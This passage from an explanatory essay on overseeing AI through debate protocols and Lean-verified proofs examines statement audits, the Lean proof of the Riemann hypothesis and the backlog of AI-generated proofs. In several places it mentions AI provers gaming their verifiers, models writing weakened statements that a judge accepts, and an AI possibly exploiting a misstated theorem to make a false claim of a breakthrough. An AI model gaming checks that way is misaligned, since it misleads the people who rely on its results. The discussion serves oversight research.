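A debater can build such an argument without knowing where its error lies. The debater chooses a subclaim that is probably true if the answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong, argues for the answer from that subclaim, and repeats the process. If the answer is wrong and the subclaims are independent, the chance that ten of them are all true is about one in a thousand. The argument then almost certainly contains a false premise, but the debater doesn't know which one it is and can defend each premise sincerely.

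Part of the difficulty is that experts can know something from experience without having a step-by-step argument for it. After treating hundreds of patients, a doctor may be justifiably confident that a drug is wrong for a particular patient. If she has to justify this in small steps that a layperson can check, the result may be a long argument that looks nothing like her own thinking. Her experience then helps her little in finding the false step in an equally long argument for the opposite conclusion.

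Barnes and Christiano conclude that judges can trust a large argument in two situations: when it is small enough for random checks to find a single flaw, or when it is robust enough to remain correct unless it contains many flaws. They believe many important decisions have no argument of either kind.

### Asking for probabilities

The prover-estimator protocol of Brown-Cohen and colleagues builds on the idea of a robust argument. The honest opponent no longer has to find the error, and only has to be suitably uncertain about where it is. One model, the prover, makes the argument. The other, the estimator, assigns probabilities to its parts. In outline, the debate runs as follows:

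1. The prover says whether a claim is true, and the estimator gives the probability that it is. The prover earns more on average if the estimator's number favours the prover's answer.
2. The prover says whether the estimator's number is too high, too low or about right, and divides the claim into subclaims.
3. The estimator gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how likely they are to be true together.
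4. The protocol works out what these imply for the original claim. If they differ from the estimator's earlier number in the direction the prover named, the prover earns the size of the difference. If they differ in the other direction, the prover loses it.
5. The prover picks one subclaim, and the process repeats with that subclaim as the new claim.
6. In the last round, a person judges the remaining small claim, and the same scoring rule compares the estimator's number with the person's verdict.

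The estimator loses whatever the prover gains. Later rounds count for more so that an honest prover can make up for small early losses when the estimator's numbers are finally checked against a human's verdict.

In the argument with 100 subclaims, for example, the estimator can state that exactly one subclaim is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one. It then gives each subclaim a 99% chance of being true and the whole argument no chance. To gain on average, the prover has to find a probability that it can predict is too high or too low. If it picks a subclaim at random and says that 99% is too low, it gains 0.01 in 99 cases out of 100 and loses 0.99 in the other. Its average gain is zero, so a prover that cannot find its own error gains nothing from hiding it.

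### What the protocol gives up

A dishonest estimator can treat an honest argument in the same way. Suppose all 100 subclaims are true, and the estimator again gives each one a 99% chance of being true and the whole argument no chance. An honest prover can say that 99% is too low and will always be right, but it earns only 0.01, so the estimator can deny a true claim with almost no penalty.

When an argument depends less on each part, the estimator has to make larger errors to sustain such a denial. Suppose two-thirds of all studies show that a drug works, and the claim is that most studies do. To deny it, the estimator has to doubt enough of the favourable studies to remove the majority. Even if it spreads that doubt evenly, its probability for each favourable study has to be wrong by a quarter. An honest prover can then earn 0.25, which is 25 times as much as before.

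The researchers call this property stability. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being judged wrongly, the conclusion has at most a probability ρε of being wrong. The argument that relies on a majority of studies has ρ = 4, while the one that needs all 100 subclaims has ρ = 100. The number of debates needed for a useful training signal grows roughly as ρ^d, where d is the number of layers of subclaims. With three layers, that is about 64 debates for ρ = 4 and a million for ρ = 100.

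The protocol rejects true claims that have no stable argument. This makes the protocol less useful, but its guarantee against false claims does not depend on stability. An honest prover also has to have the right answer to every subclaim it uses, so the protocol would not help a model that can identify the right answer but can't break it down into subclaims it can answer correctly.

The estimator needs more computing power than the prover, and the theoretical bound includes a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims in each round. That factor is 64 for two subclaims, about a billion for ten, and a 91-digit number for 100. A real debate would therefore have to split a long argument into many layers with only a few subclaims each.

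The proof shows that a good estimator exists, but its method for constructing one requires the true answers, so developers would have to hope that ordinary training finds one. The guarantee applies to average rewards, so an individual verdict can be wrong. The paper reports no experiments. Three researchers found and corrected a mistake in the main theorem of the first version, and later became co-authors. The revised version appeared in July 2026.

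Mathematical proofs are a poor fit for this protocol because a single false step can invalidate the whole argument. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest using debate for claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence, and requiring models to write their mathematical subclaims in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step of a proof.

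## Machine-checked proofs and the statement a human must still read

In Lean, a small program called the kernel checks every step of a proof, so no step is left for a person to judge, as one is in even a well-designed debate. Leonardo de Moura introduced Lean in 2013, and its users have since built Mathlib, a shared library of definitions and theorems. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes the "trust bottleneck" that Lean addresses: no researcher can personally verify every result.

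An author writes a theorem's statement in Lean and then its proof. Lean's kernel accepts the proof only if every step follows by fixed rules from Lean's axioms, the definitions and earlier results. If the author has skipped a step, a reader can find the gap by having Lean list everything the theorem assumes.

Machine checking makes long arguments much safer to rely on. A small chance of error at each step adds up over many steps, and a human reader may miss the faulty one. The kernel rejects any proof with a faulty step, however well written it is, so training a model on the kernel's results doesn't reward it for sounding convincing.

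A person still has to read the formal statement and its definitions to check that they mean the same as the original question. This check is called a statement audit. The person can skip the intermediate results because, as Mickus and Petkevičius (2026) explain in *ProofVMM*, even a bizarre one can't make a faithful final statement false once the kernel has accepted the whole proof.

### Three versions of one inequality

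Mickus and Petkevičius illustrate the audit with the inequality between arithmetic and geometric means. For any two non-negative numbers, the square root of their product is at most their average. For 4 and 9, the root is 6 and the average is 6.5. The table gives three ways to state this in Lean, all with the conclusion √(ab) ≤ (a + b)/2.

| Version | Assumptions about a and b | What a proof would establish |
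|---|---|---|
| Faithful | a ≥ 0 and b ≥ 0 | The inequality as people know it |
| Weakened | a ≥ 1 and b ≥ 1 | Only the cases where both numbers are at least 1 |
| Altered | a + b ≥ 0 | The original cases, plus some that make no sense |

Lean compiles all three statements, and its kernel would accept a correct proof of any of them. The weakened theorem does not cover the numbers ¼ and 1. A reader who noticed this could still prove the inequality for them by multiplying both by 4, applying the theorem to 1 and 4, and dividing the result by 4. The method works for this inequality, but many weakened theorems can't be repaired this way.

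The altered version depends on a convention in Lean. Lean's functions have to return a value for every input, so its users chose arbitrary values for inputs where an operation is normally undefined, such as 0 for 1/0. The numbers 10 and −1 have a positive sum, but their product, −10, has no real square root. Lean returns 0 for that root, which is less than the numbers' average of 4.5, so the inequality holds.

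Conventions like this can change what a statement means without causing an error message. In a session with a DeepSeek model, Mickus and Petkevičius found the expression 12^(1/7), which should be about 1.43. Lean treated 1/7 as a division of whole numbers, which gives 0, so it evaluated the expression as 1.

Some misstatements are noticed because they are impossible to prove. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London gives an example in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on his Xena blog. Fermat's Last Theorem concerns positive whole numbers, but Lean's natural numbers include 0. A careless author might therefore write that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers a, b and c when n is at least 3. That is false, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the kernel will not accept any proof of it. A weakened statement is more dangerous because it is true and usually easier to prove than the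 original.

### How experts nearly misstated the Riemann hypothesis

Experts make such slips too. The Riemann zeta function, ζ(s), is the sum of 1/nˢ over all positive whole numbers n when s is greater than 1. Bernhard Riemann extended it to all complex numbers except 1 and showed that its zeros control how the prime numbers are distributed. The function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. The Riemann hypothesis, which he conjectured in 1859, is that every other zero has real part ½.

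In *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, Loeffler and Stoll (2025) describe how they added the statement of the Riemann hypothesis to Mathlib. In the version Loeffler first announced, every s with ζ(s) = 0 had to have real part ½ unless s was a negative even integer. Buzzard and Jordan Ellenberg pointed out a problem at s = 1, where ζ is undefined but Lean's function still returns an arbitrary value. If that value had been 0, the formal statement would have been false whether or not the hypothesis is true, and a proof-searching program could have "disproved" the Riemann hypothesis.

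The value at 1 was an unplanned result of conventions used earlier in the construction. After a delicate calculation, Loeffler and Stoll proved that it is ½(γ − log 4π), or about −0.98, where γ is a constant of about 0.58. The announced statement was therefore sound, by luck. Mathlib's version now explicitly excludes s = 1. Loeffler and Stoll warned that an AI system might exploit such an oversight and lead mathematicians to believe it had settled a famous conjecture.

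### Seventeen million lines

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The proof also covers a generalisation to a related family of functions. He published it only as Lean code, with about 17 million lines in 175,187 files. Torres (2026) reports in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. Reading them at 100 pages a day would take almost seven years.

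Mathematicians confirmed the proof in about a day. Eight days before the release, Buzzard's post had listed four questions to ask about any Lean proof, especially one written by AI. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the proof met all four criteria. Two mathematicians also published detailed records of their own checks: Sutherland (2026) in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* and Rubinstein (2026) in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*.

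| Question | Check | Who did it |
|---|---|---|
| Does the Lean statement match the ordinary one? | Reading the statement and its definitions | Loeffler and Stoll wrote it, and experts in Lean and number theory vetted it |
| Does the code compile? | Compiling all the modules | Sutherland, Rubinstein and dozens of others |
| Does the code prove that statement? | Comparing the theorem with Mathlib's statement, using two programs | Members of the Lean community, including Sutherland |
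| Is the proof valid, or does it exploit a bug in the kernel? | Running several kernels on the whole proof | Sutherland, Rubinstein and others |

The comparison in the third row guards against an author redefining a term so that a theorem called "Riemann hypothesis" states something easier to prove. Such a change would be hard to spot in 17 million lines of code. The community therefore wrote the statement in a separate file that uses only Mathlib, and both programs confirmed that Alpöge's theorem was the same statement.

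For the last row, people ran the kernels on an exported copy of the proof, so that malicious code in the original files could not interfere. One independent kernel, nanoda, took 28 minutes on a large computer. Another, con-leche, took just over three minutes. An older version of con-leche gave no verdict because it did not support one type of definition in the proof.

Only the first question required knowledge of number theory. The other three required large computers and people who could run the software. The experts also judged the statement before the proof existed, so they did not have to judge it while excited about a result, and their work will apply to any later proof of the same statement.

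Even this audit took more than reading one sentence, because Mathlib defines ζ through an integral rather than the familiar sum. Loeffler and Stoll used this definition to prove several known facts, including that ζ(2) = π²/6 and that the function equals Euler's product over the primes. A faulty definition would be unlikely to pass all of these tests.

According to Torres, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a conventional 940-page draft by Alessandro Masullo on the day of Alpöge's release. The draft, written without AI, set out to prove the same generalised hypothesis, and another mathematician had been reading it for months. About eight hours after posting it, Vakil added that several people had used AI models to find problems in it.

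### Statements that nobody has audited

The Riemann hypothesis was an unusually easy case for the first question. Mathlib lacks many of the definitions that other theorems need. According to Buzzard's Xena post, a proposed Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, a central problem in geometry, relies on more than 10,000 lines of code beyond Mathlib.

The company Axiom announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, the theorem that lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The theorem's Lean statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-written library. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the exceptional cases on the list. He thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it. The proof is good evidence against a false statement, such as the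 careless version of Fermat's theorem, but much weaker evidence against a true statement that is easier to prove than the intended theorem.

The Lean code may also be about a different claim from the paper's. OpenAI's October 2026 release included Lean code for 290 results, and for about 38 of them the code did not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had never claimed that it did.

Even a correct Lean proof of the right statement may not support the written proof published with it. Torres describes *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026), in which Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen show that the Lean proof of an OpenAI result about the equations of fluid flow does not correspond to the written one. Someone who studies the written proof to learn why the result holds can't assume that Lean's kernel has checked that argument.

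### Ten projects and five "proved" labels

In November 2026, Mickus and Petkevičius audited a less famous effort, in which volunteers and AI agents on a website called Prove2Me were working on fast methods for multiplying large whole numbers. The fastest known methods take roughly n log n steps for numbers with n binary digits. Each project aimed to prove that about n(log n)^(1−κ) steps are enough for some positive κ, where a larger κ means a faster method.

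The campaign had ten projects, and the site marked five of them as proved.

| Projects | Site's label | Finding of the audit |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Proved | The full claim is established |
| 2 | Proved | The proof covers only a special case with fixed numbers |
| 2 | Open | The statement is faithful, but one part of the proof is missing |
| 3 | Open | The statement omits five assumptions that the original proposal needs |

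The largest κ among the three complete results is 2^−129, or about 1.5 × 10^−39. These results matter in theory but would save no noticeable time on any computer. The two partial results aimed for values around 0.00004 and 0.00005. A visitor looking for the strongest result labeled "proved" would therefore have picked one of the partial ones.

Counting proved theorems makes the results look even better. The site marked 88% of the campaign's 289 separate entries as proved. But such a count can grow without much progress, as Mickus and Petkevičius saw in the session with the DeepSeek model. The model wrote 21 theorems that the kernel accepted, but none of them helped close the gap in the project it was working on. It had also spent several turns on theorems about a table of 1,152 by 1,152 inputs before it looked at a project file where 1,152 was the count of something else.

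Only one person judged whether the statements were faithful, and another auditor might have classified some of them differently, especially when deciding between a special case and a full claim. Mickus and Petkevičius also relied on the website's own record that the kernel had accepted the proofs. Their results come from a single campaign, so three out of five is not an estimate of how often "proved" labels are accurate elsewhere.

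### Can a model do the audit?

If reading statements is the remaining human task, developers will want to automate it. Mickus and Petkevičius cite results that the makers of LeanTrail, a tool that matches mathematical papers with Lean code, reported for two models. In 17.9% of the cases where Gemini 3.8 Flash judged that the code fully formalised a paper's claim, the Lean statement was weaker than the claim. GPT-6 Sol never made that mistake, but it recognised only 52.4% of the claims that the code had formalised.

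A cautious judge like GPT-6 Sol could still save a lot of work. Suppose 900 of 1,000 statements are faithful and the model keeps the same rates. It would approve about 472, all of them faithful, and leave 528 for a person to read, including the 100 unfaithful ones. Gemini's approvals would be less useful, since a person would have to read all of them to find the roughly one in six that are unfaithful.

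LeanTrail's benchmark has only 98 items, so a model with no false approvals on it might still make some on a larger set. Training could also teach a model to produce weakened statements that its judge accepts, just as provers in earlier experiments learned to exploit their verifiers. Bastounis and colleagues proved that no general procedure can decide in every case whether a translation into formal language has kept the original meaning. This doesn't stop people or programs from settling particular cases.

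### What Lean does not explain

A Lean certificate establishes that a theorem is true, but people may learn very little from it about why. In another project, dozens of Claude agents spent 11 days translating a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into 13 million lines of Lean. Buzzard, who had a five-year grant to do the same with human collaborators, compiled the code himself. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports him as saying that we learn nothing about mathematics from the result. Mathematicians had known a proof of that theorem since the 1990s, but the Lean code for the Riemann hypothesis was the first complete proof, so they had no earlier explanation to consult.

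Only one of the original code files contained comments, according to *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行*, a Chinese news article about efforts to shorten the code (Jay, 2026). The final argument made up only 6.6% of the proof, and the rest built the tools it needed. Volunteers tried to remove unused code automatically, but they could cut only about 8%, and their shortened version never compiled.

On November 25, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic published two versions they had rewritten with Claude. The compact edition has about 76,000 lines, and the edition for human readers has about 300,000. The theorem statements are identical to the originals, so nobody had to audit them again. By the next day, Rubinstein had confirmed the compact edition with six kernels. According to Jay, it compiles in one to two hours on a machine with 12 processor cores and 24 gigabytes of memory, while the original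 took 21 hours on a powerful rented server.

Several people have also begun to explain the argument in ordinary mathematical language. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) is an illustrated guide that divides the proof into 14 components. The proof centres on one hard estimate, an upper bound on certain sums over prime numbers. The guide describes the steps from this bound to the Riemann hypothesis as well understood. If ζ had a zero where the hypothesis forbids one, the sums would exceed the bound.

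Rubinstein's draft exposition was 164 pages long on November 21 and 265 pages a day later. It derives the Riemann hypothesis from a similar bound, and the bound from thirteen further hypotheses, none of which it proves outright. On December 2, Holtz (2026) gave a short derivation in *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans*, but also left the crucial arithmetic bound unproved. By early December, readers could follow how the Riemann hypothesis depends on such a bound, but there was still no full explanation of why the bound is true. Torres reports that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson expected distilling the ideas to take years.

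Whether someone needs an explanation as well as a machine-checked proof depends on why they want the proof. A developer who rewards a model for correct proofs only needs to know that the kernel accepted them and that the formal statements match the intended claims. A mathematician who wants to use the new method on another problem needs the explanation.

### Is this trust in authority?

Benjamin Friedman, a mathematician at the Université du Québec à Montréal, raises a more basic objection in *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), published a week before Alpöge's release. He believes claims verified in Lean, but calls that belief "basically an appeal to authority". He argues that he does not know a theorem is true until he has studied it and convinced himself.

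Friedman's standard comes from Descartes, who wanted to accept nothing until it had survived every doubt. In mathematics, such doubt is also a way of learning. Friedman borrows the example that a straight line can cross a circle at most twice. Someone who tries to picture a third crossing will fail, and will come away convinced and with a better idea of why the claim is true. Friedman accepts that Lean mechanises this kind of scepticism, but he finds its certificate an unsatisfying substitute for working through the doubts oneself.

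Still, trusting a certificate differs from trusting an expert's opinion, because strangers can repeat the check without knowing any number theory. Dozens of people compiled Alpöge's proof and obtained the same exported file. Sutherland published that file with instructions, and the fastest check needs about 50 gigabytes of memory. Anyone who suspects a bug in one kernel can use another, which different people wrote in a different programming language.

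But independent kernels have failed together. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about a simple rule for generating sequences of numbers. Lean's official kernel and nanoda both accepted the proof, but it was invalid. It used a bug that let a faulty expression through the official kernel unchecked. Discussing the episode in *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), a post on his blog Machine Logic, Lawrence Paulson says he knows of no case in which an independent checker caught an error that a proof assistant's own kernel had missed.

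De Moura (2026) points out in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that the false proof needed two unrelated bugs, one in each program. The copy of nanoda used was also a week out of date, and its developers had already fixed their bug. A current version would presumably have rejected the proof and given Paulson his first example. The Lean team published a fix one hour after receiving a small demonstration of the problem.

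The team has since added kernels with mathematical guarantees. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (De Moura, 2026) describes con-leche, which has a proof that it can't accept a contradiction as long as ordinary set theory is consistent. A bug in the software that turns con-leche into a running program could still cause a wrong verdict, so the team also made con-ron, a version in the programming language Rust that is unlikely to be affected by the same bug.

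An undetected error in the proof is very unlikely after so many separate checks, although some of them relied on Claude, which had helped to write the proof. Claude wrote con-leche and its guarantee under Joachim Breitner's supervision, and Lean's official kernel checked that guarantee. Sutherland and Rubinstein also used Claude to run their checks. But nanoda, which Chris Bailey wrote, accepted the proof too, and sceptics can run the published commands without any AI.

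Most people can't read Mathlib's statement, so they will still have to trust the experts who vetted it. This is trust in authority, but the statement is short and public, and any number theorist who learns Lean can inspect it. Running more kernels won't resolve Friedman's complaint that a certificate doesn't replace personal understanding.

### Questions with no formal statement

Most questions people ask models have no formal statement to audit. A programmer could write the advice about Ana's contract in Lean, with the mailbox rule and the dates as assumptions. Lean's kernel would accept the conclusion that she has a contract, because it follows from those assumptions. A lawyer would still have to notice that the rule doesn't fit her case, which was already the difficult part without Lean.

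The same problem arises with the numbers in medical advice. A formal version of the advice about the blood thinner could contain the probability of a serious bleed, the probability of a second stroke, and a weight for how bad each would be. Lean could verify that, given these numbers, stopping the drug gives the better total. But a specialist would still have to judge the probabilities, and the patient would have to choose the weights.

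For many policy questions, people disagree even about the terms. Someone who asks whether a limit on rents would make a city fairer could define "fairer" in several reasonable ways and get a different theorem from each. They would also need assumptions about how landlords and tenants respond. Two economists who disagree about the answer probably also disagree about those assumptions, and the kernel will accept a valid proof from either.

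## When proofs arrive faster than experts can read them

Even when a question has a formal statement, somebody has to find time to audit it. This became a practical problem in 2026, when OpenAI began publishing its models' proofs in batches. *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity* (Kallel and El Louadi, 2026) compares how mathematicians received two of these results.

The first concerned Paul Erdős's 1946 question of how many pairs among n points on a flat surface can lie exactly one unit apart. Mathematicians expected grids to be close to the best arrangement, with the number of pairs growing only slightly faster than n. On May 20, OpenAI announced that a model had found arrangements that beat this by a fixed power of n. The same day, Alon, Bloom and colleagues published *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture*, which gives a "short, digested, human-verified version"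 of the proof and traces its main ideas to earlier mathematics. Timothy Gowers, one of those colleagues, indicated that he would recommend the result to the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal.

Kallel and El Louadi list five authors for this digest, but it has nine. The nine almost certainly had the proof before the announcement, since they could hardly have digested it and written their reflections in a few hours.

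On August 1, OpenAI published ten more results, each with a Lean proof. In *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, the company took responsibility for their correctness but credited the mathematical arguments to the model. Four weeks later, people were still arguing about one of the results.

### The dispute over Connes's conjecture

The disputed result is about groups, which are collections of moves that people can combine and undo, such as the quarter turns of a dial or the flips of two light switches. Mathematicians can build an object called a von Neumann algebra from any group, and different groups sometimes give the same algebra. The dial and the switches do, even though it takes four quarter turns to return the dial to its starting position, while doing any flip twice restores the switches.

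Around 1980, Alain Connes conjectured that this never happens to groups that meet two conditions, ICC and property (T). ICC requires every element except the identity to have infinitely many conjugates, which are roughly the versions of that element seen from elsewhere in the group. This excludes small groups like the two above. Property (T) restricts how a group can act on certain spaces. Shuoxing Zhou (2026), in *ICC property (T) groups without W∗-superrigidity*, explains that OpenAI's counterexample uses the same difference as between the dial and the switches. One of its groups has elements that return to the start only after four repetitions, and the other has none.

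Within a day, J. L. Nielsen published a critique claiming that one of the groups met neither condition. Nielsen had traced the argument through 37,000 lines of Lean, according to *数学家24小时驳回OpenAI攻破的猜想*, an article in the Chinese outlet QbitAI (梦晨, 2026). Nielsen argued that the steps meant to establish ICC dealt with a transformed version of the group, and also wrote the objections in Lean.

According to Kallel and El Louadi, a mathematician at OpenAI rebutted the critique, and other people found an apparent error in its group theory. Some readers suspected a model had written the critique. Others decided which side was right by asking language models.

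The objection about ICC is hard to reconcile with how Lean works. Kallel and El Louadi report that the Lean statement includes the ICC condition, with its standard definition. If the steps did not apply to the groups in the theorem, Lean's kernel should have rejected the proof. It also wouldn't matter if those groups differed from the ones in the written description, because any pair with the right properties disproves the conjecture.

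A faulty definition could still have caused trouble. Kallel and El Louadi point out that the Lean definition of property (T) covers only spaces at the same level of Lean's hierarchy of types as the group. This is probably harmless, because for countable groups fairly small spaces are enough, and these exist at the lowest level. But only someone who knows both the mathematics and Lean would think to check whether the restriction matters.

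Connes's conjecture is false whether or not OpenAI's code is correct. With help from GPT-5.6 Sol, Zhou found a different pair of groups that disproves it, and had a draft proof by July 27, before OpenAI's announcement. The written proof is about 20 pages long, and a colleague read it carefully. Zhou also says OpenAI's groups meet both conditions, contrary to the critique. A paper on Anthropic's website, *Two non-isomorphic ICC property (T) groups with isomorphic group von Neumann algebras*, gives another pair, and the online encyclopedia MathWorld treats OpenAI's result as established. On September 13, theHigherGeometer (2026) was still sharing the critique's abstract, including the statement that "the conjecture remains open".

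No specialist seems to have published an audit of OpenAI's Lean statement. Anyone who only wants to know whether the conjecture is true can read Zhou's proof instead. But OpenAI's construction also answers a question that Zhou's two groups leave open, by giving infinitely many groups with the same algebra, and anyone who relies on that answer still needs OpenAI's argument.

Zhou adds that specialists had come to think the original conjecture was too broad and had formulated a narrower one. Even a careful reader could not learn this from the Lean code.

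### Short files with 218 definitions

Kallel and El Louadi measured how much of the August release a person would have to read. The proofs take up 20.6 MB, 379 times as much as the statements, which OpenAI put in separate files totaling 55.6 KB. The statement for Connes's conjecture is 223 lines long, and a reader with the right expertise could read it in an afternoon.

Judging those lines would take longer, because the 12 statement files contain 218 definitions of their own and an auditor has to compare each one with standard usage. The Connes file has 22, including its own versions of ICC, property (T) and the von Neumann algebra. Kallel and El Louadi think that certifying it would take days, and that few people both specialise in this field and read Lean fluently.

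Among the other files, two need only three definitions each, while one about arranging points on spheres has 60. The file for a result about the closest vector problem has 40, including its own definitions of a computer and a hard problem. Some modern encryption depends on this problem being hard, so a cryptographer would want to know that the file uses "hard" in its usual sense.

Kallel and El Louadi recommend using Mathlib's definitions wherever they exist, since many people have already examined them. They do not report how many of the 218 definitions had an equivalent in Mathlib, and some were probably unavoidable.

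Small differences in a statement can matter even when every definition is sound. In the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, the density inside a ball of radius r was supposed to be at most

π/√18 + c/r,

with one constant c for all packings. In 2017, Scharf noticed that the argument allowed a different c for each packing. The two versions differ only in the order of "for every packing" and "there is a constant", much as "everyone has a mother" differs from "someone is everyone's mother".

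OpenAI's records describe the August code as "agent-reviewed". Kallel and El Louadi take this to mean that no human specialist checked the statements, although they concede that someone may have done so without recording it. They attribute the difference between May and August to the lack of a specialist check. Their evidence is thin, because they chose one disputed result out of ten and compared it with a result that had nine well-known mathematicians behind it.

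They also argue that no program could replace the human auditor. To compare a formal statement with an informal question, a program would need a formal version of the question, and somebody would have to check that version too. James Fetzer made a similar argument about computer programs in 1988. The argument about auditors rules out a complete formal check, but not fallible audits by language models like those described earlier.

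### How a backlog grows

Suppose a developer spends a budget B on proofs in one field each month, and each proof costs g. Specialists in that field can spare H hours a month for audits, and each audit takes a hours. Then

new proofs per month = B/g

audits per month = H/a.

Suppose a monthly budget of $100,000 pays for proofs that cost $2,000 each, so 50 arrive each month. If 15 specialists can each spare ten hours a month and an audit takes 15 hours, they can audit ten of those proofs. The table shows what happens if one of these invented numbers changes.

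| Situation | New proofs per month | Audits per month | Growth of the backlog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original numbers | 50 | 10 | 40 |
| A proof costs half as much | 100 | 10 | 90 |
| An audit takes half as long | 50 | 20 | 30 |
| An audit takes three hours | 50 | 50 | 0 |

With the original numbers, 480 proofs would be waiting after a year. Clearing them would take another four years, even if no more arrived.

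Kallel and El Louadi argue that models are driving g towards zero while H and a stay roughly the same. Automation also removes an incidental check. Anyone who read a proof line by line had to understand the objects in it, and would probably notice anything odd in the theorem's statement. With Lean, nobody has to read the lines, so nobody examines the statement unless they set out to audit it.

The actual value of g is uncertain. Kallel and El Louadi put the August cost below $2,000 per problem. Willison (2026) gave the same estimate but noted that OpenAI had not said how many attempts had failed. The announcement quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* could also mean $2,000 for all ten problems.

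The claim that audits will keep taking a lot of expert time is too pessimistic for some fields. Specialists can approve a list of statements in advance, as they did for the Riemann hypothesis, and a developer can then have a model try to prove them. The backlog is mainly a problem when each proof comes with its own statement and definitions.

A backlog also does little harm if nobody uses its results, so specialists can start with the theorems that other work depends on. Prioritizing this way is harder when a developer rewards a model for each proof as it arrives, because an unfaithful statement then affects training before any specialist reads it.

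### 722 manuscripts in one day

According to OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, the company began training a new internal model on August 28, and by September 21 the model had solved more than 100 long-standing open problems. On October 6, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 problems.

OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* mentions Lean proofs for "many" of the results but gives no number. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) gives a breakdown from four days after the release. The model had fully solved 63% of the problems and settled special cases of another 27%. Complete Lean proofs existed for 42%, but nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

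The notes accompanying the release include a warning that "some of the unformalized results could have issues" (Fortnow, *OpenAI Math Collection*, 2026). Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) describes a sign error that invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others relied on. OpenAI withdrew all three. Leech and colleagues counted 14 more manuscripts that needed repairs, and they consider such repairs normal in advanced mathematics.

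These 17 manuscripts make up about 2% of the release. That figure depends partly on how much of the release people had read, and few could have read much of it in four days, so it is not an estimate of the release's error rate.

The withdrawals show that one mistake can spread when new results depend on each other. One paper in the release is about whether any algorithm can tell if an equation has a solution in fractions. Its proof depends on two other results from the same release that no one had confirmed at the time. A specialist who finds no mistake in the paper's 62 pages still can't be sure of the conclusion.

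The other extreme is a 199-page proof that the zeta function has no zeros with real part above 7/8. A proof of the full Riemann hypothesis superseded it in November. The theorem's Lean statement is nine lines long and uses Mathlib's definition of the zeta function, so an auditor had almost nothing new to read. Outsiders also repeated the Lean check.

Unlike the August release, this one also included the number of problems attempted. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* reports that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, or nearly 11 for each one in the release. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate the computing cost of a result at $100 to $1,000. If an attempt costs $500 whether or not it succeeds, g is about $5,400.

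Auditing the Lean statements would not be very expensive, but no single person could do it. At 15 hours each, the 156 or so problems with complete Lean proofs would take about 2,300 hours, or a little over a year of one person's full-time work. At $200 an hour, that comes to less than half a million dollars. The problems come from most areas of mathematics, and each needs a specialist who also reads Lean and is willing to spend days on somebody else's theorem. The other 216 problems would take far more time, because people would also have to read the proofs.

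### Whether an unread proof counts as knowledge

In *The Industrialization of Noise*, DeMillo and Lipton (2026) call the October release "industrial pollution of the mathematical ecosystem". In 1979 they and Alan Perlis argued that people come to trust a theorem through a social process in which mathematicians read, doubt, simplify, teach and use it. They now argue that posting hundreds of dense proofs skips this process, separates solving a problem from understanding it, and produces "dead logical artifacts".

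Their argument is strongest for the proofs without Lean code. If no kernel has checked a proof and no specialist has read it, there is little reason to trust it beyond the model's track record, which is hard to establish unless people read its proofs.

The argument about trust is weaker for machine-checked proofs, as the quick acceptance of the Riemann hypothesis proof showed. *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (2026) concludes that De Millo, Lipton and Perlis were right that acceptance is social but wrong about where the social process would end up. The Riemann case fits this description because people still argued, doubted and repeated each other's work, but they focused on the statement being proved and the kernels that checked the proof.

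*The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* also mentions William Thurston's view that what mathematicians produce is human understanding. By that standard, a certificate for an unexplained proof gives mathematicians a fact they can use in other proofs but leaves most of their work undone.

### Shorter proofs and named auditors

Mathematicians sometimes simplify and explain a new proof within weeks. One result in the October release rules out Landau-Siegel zeros, hypothetical exceptions to the generalised Riemann hypothesis that would have strange effects on the prime numbers. Number theorists had tried to rule them out for decades. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reported on November 5 that mathematicians had been posting ever simpler versions of the proof.

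Ben Green of Oxford worked out one version of the proof in conversation with OpenAI's Astra model, and Terence Tao called it "particularly elegant". Kevin Barreto, an undergraduate at Cambridge, shortened the proof to three pages by looking for more elementary methods. Bryce Kerr of the University of New South Wales, who produced another version, generally doesn't read AI papers directly. He asks a model for the main ideas, tries to fill in the details himself, and goes back to the model when he gets stuck.

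This is the best evidence so far that digested versions help. They make a proof easier to understand and faster to check, since a specialist can examine three pages in far less time than a long manuscript. Kerr's method has the further advantage that he tests the model's explanation by working out the details himself, whereas someone who only read it would have to trust it.

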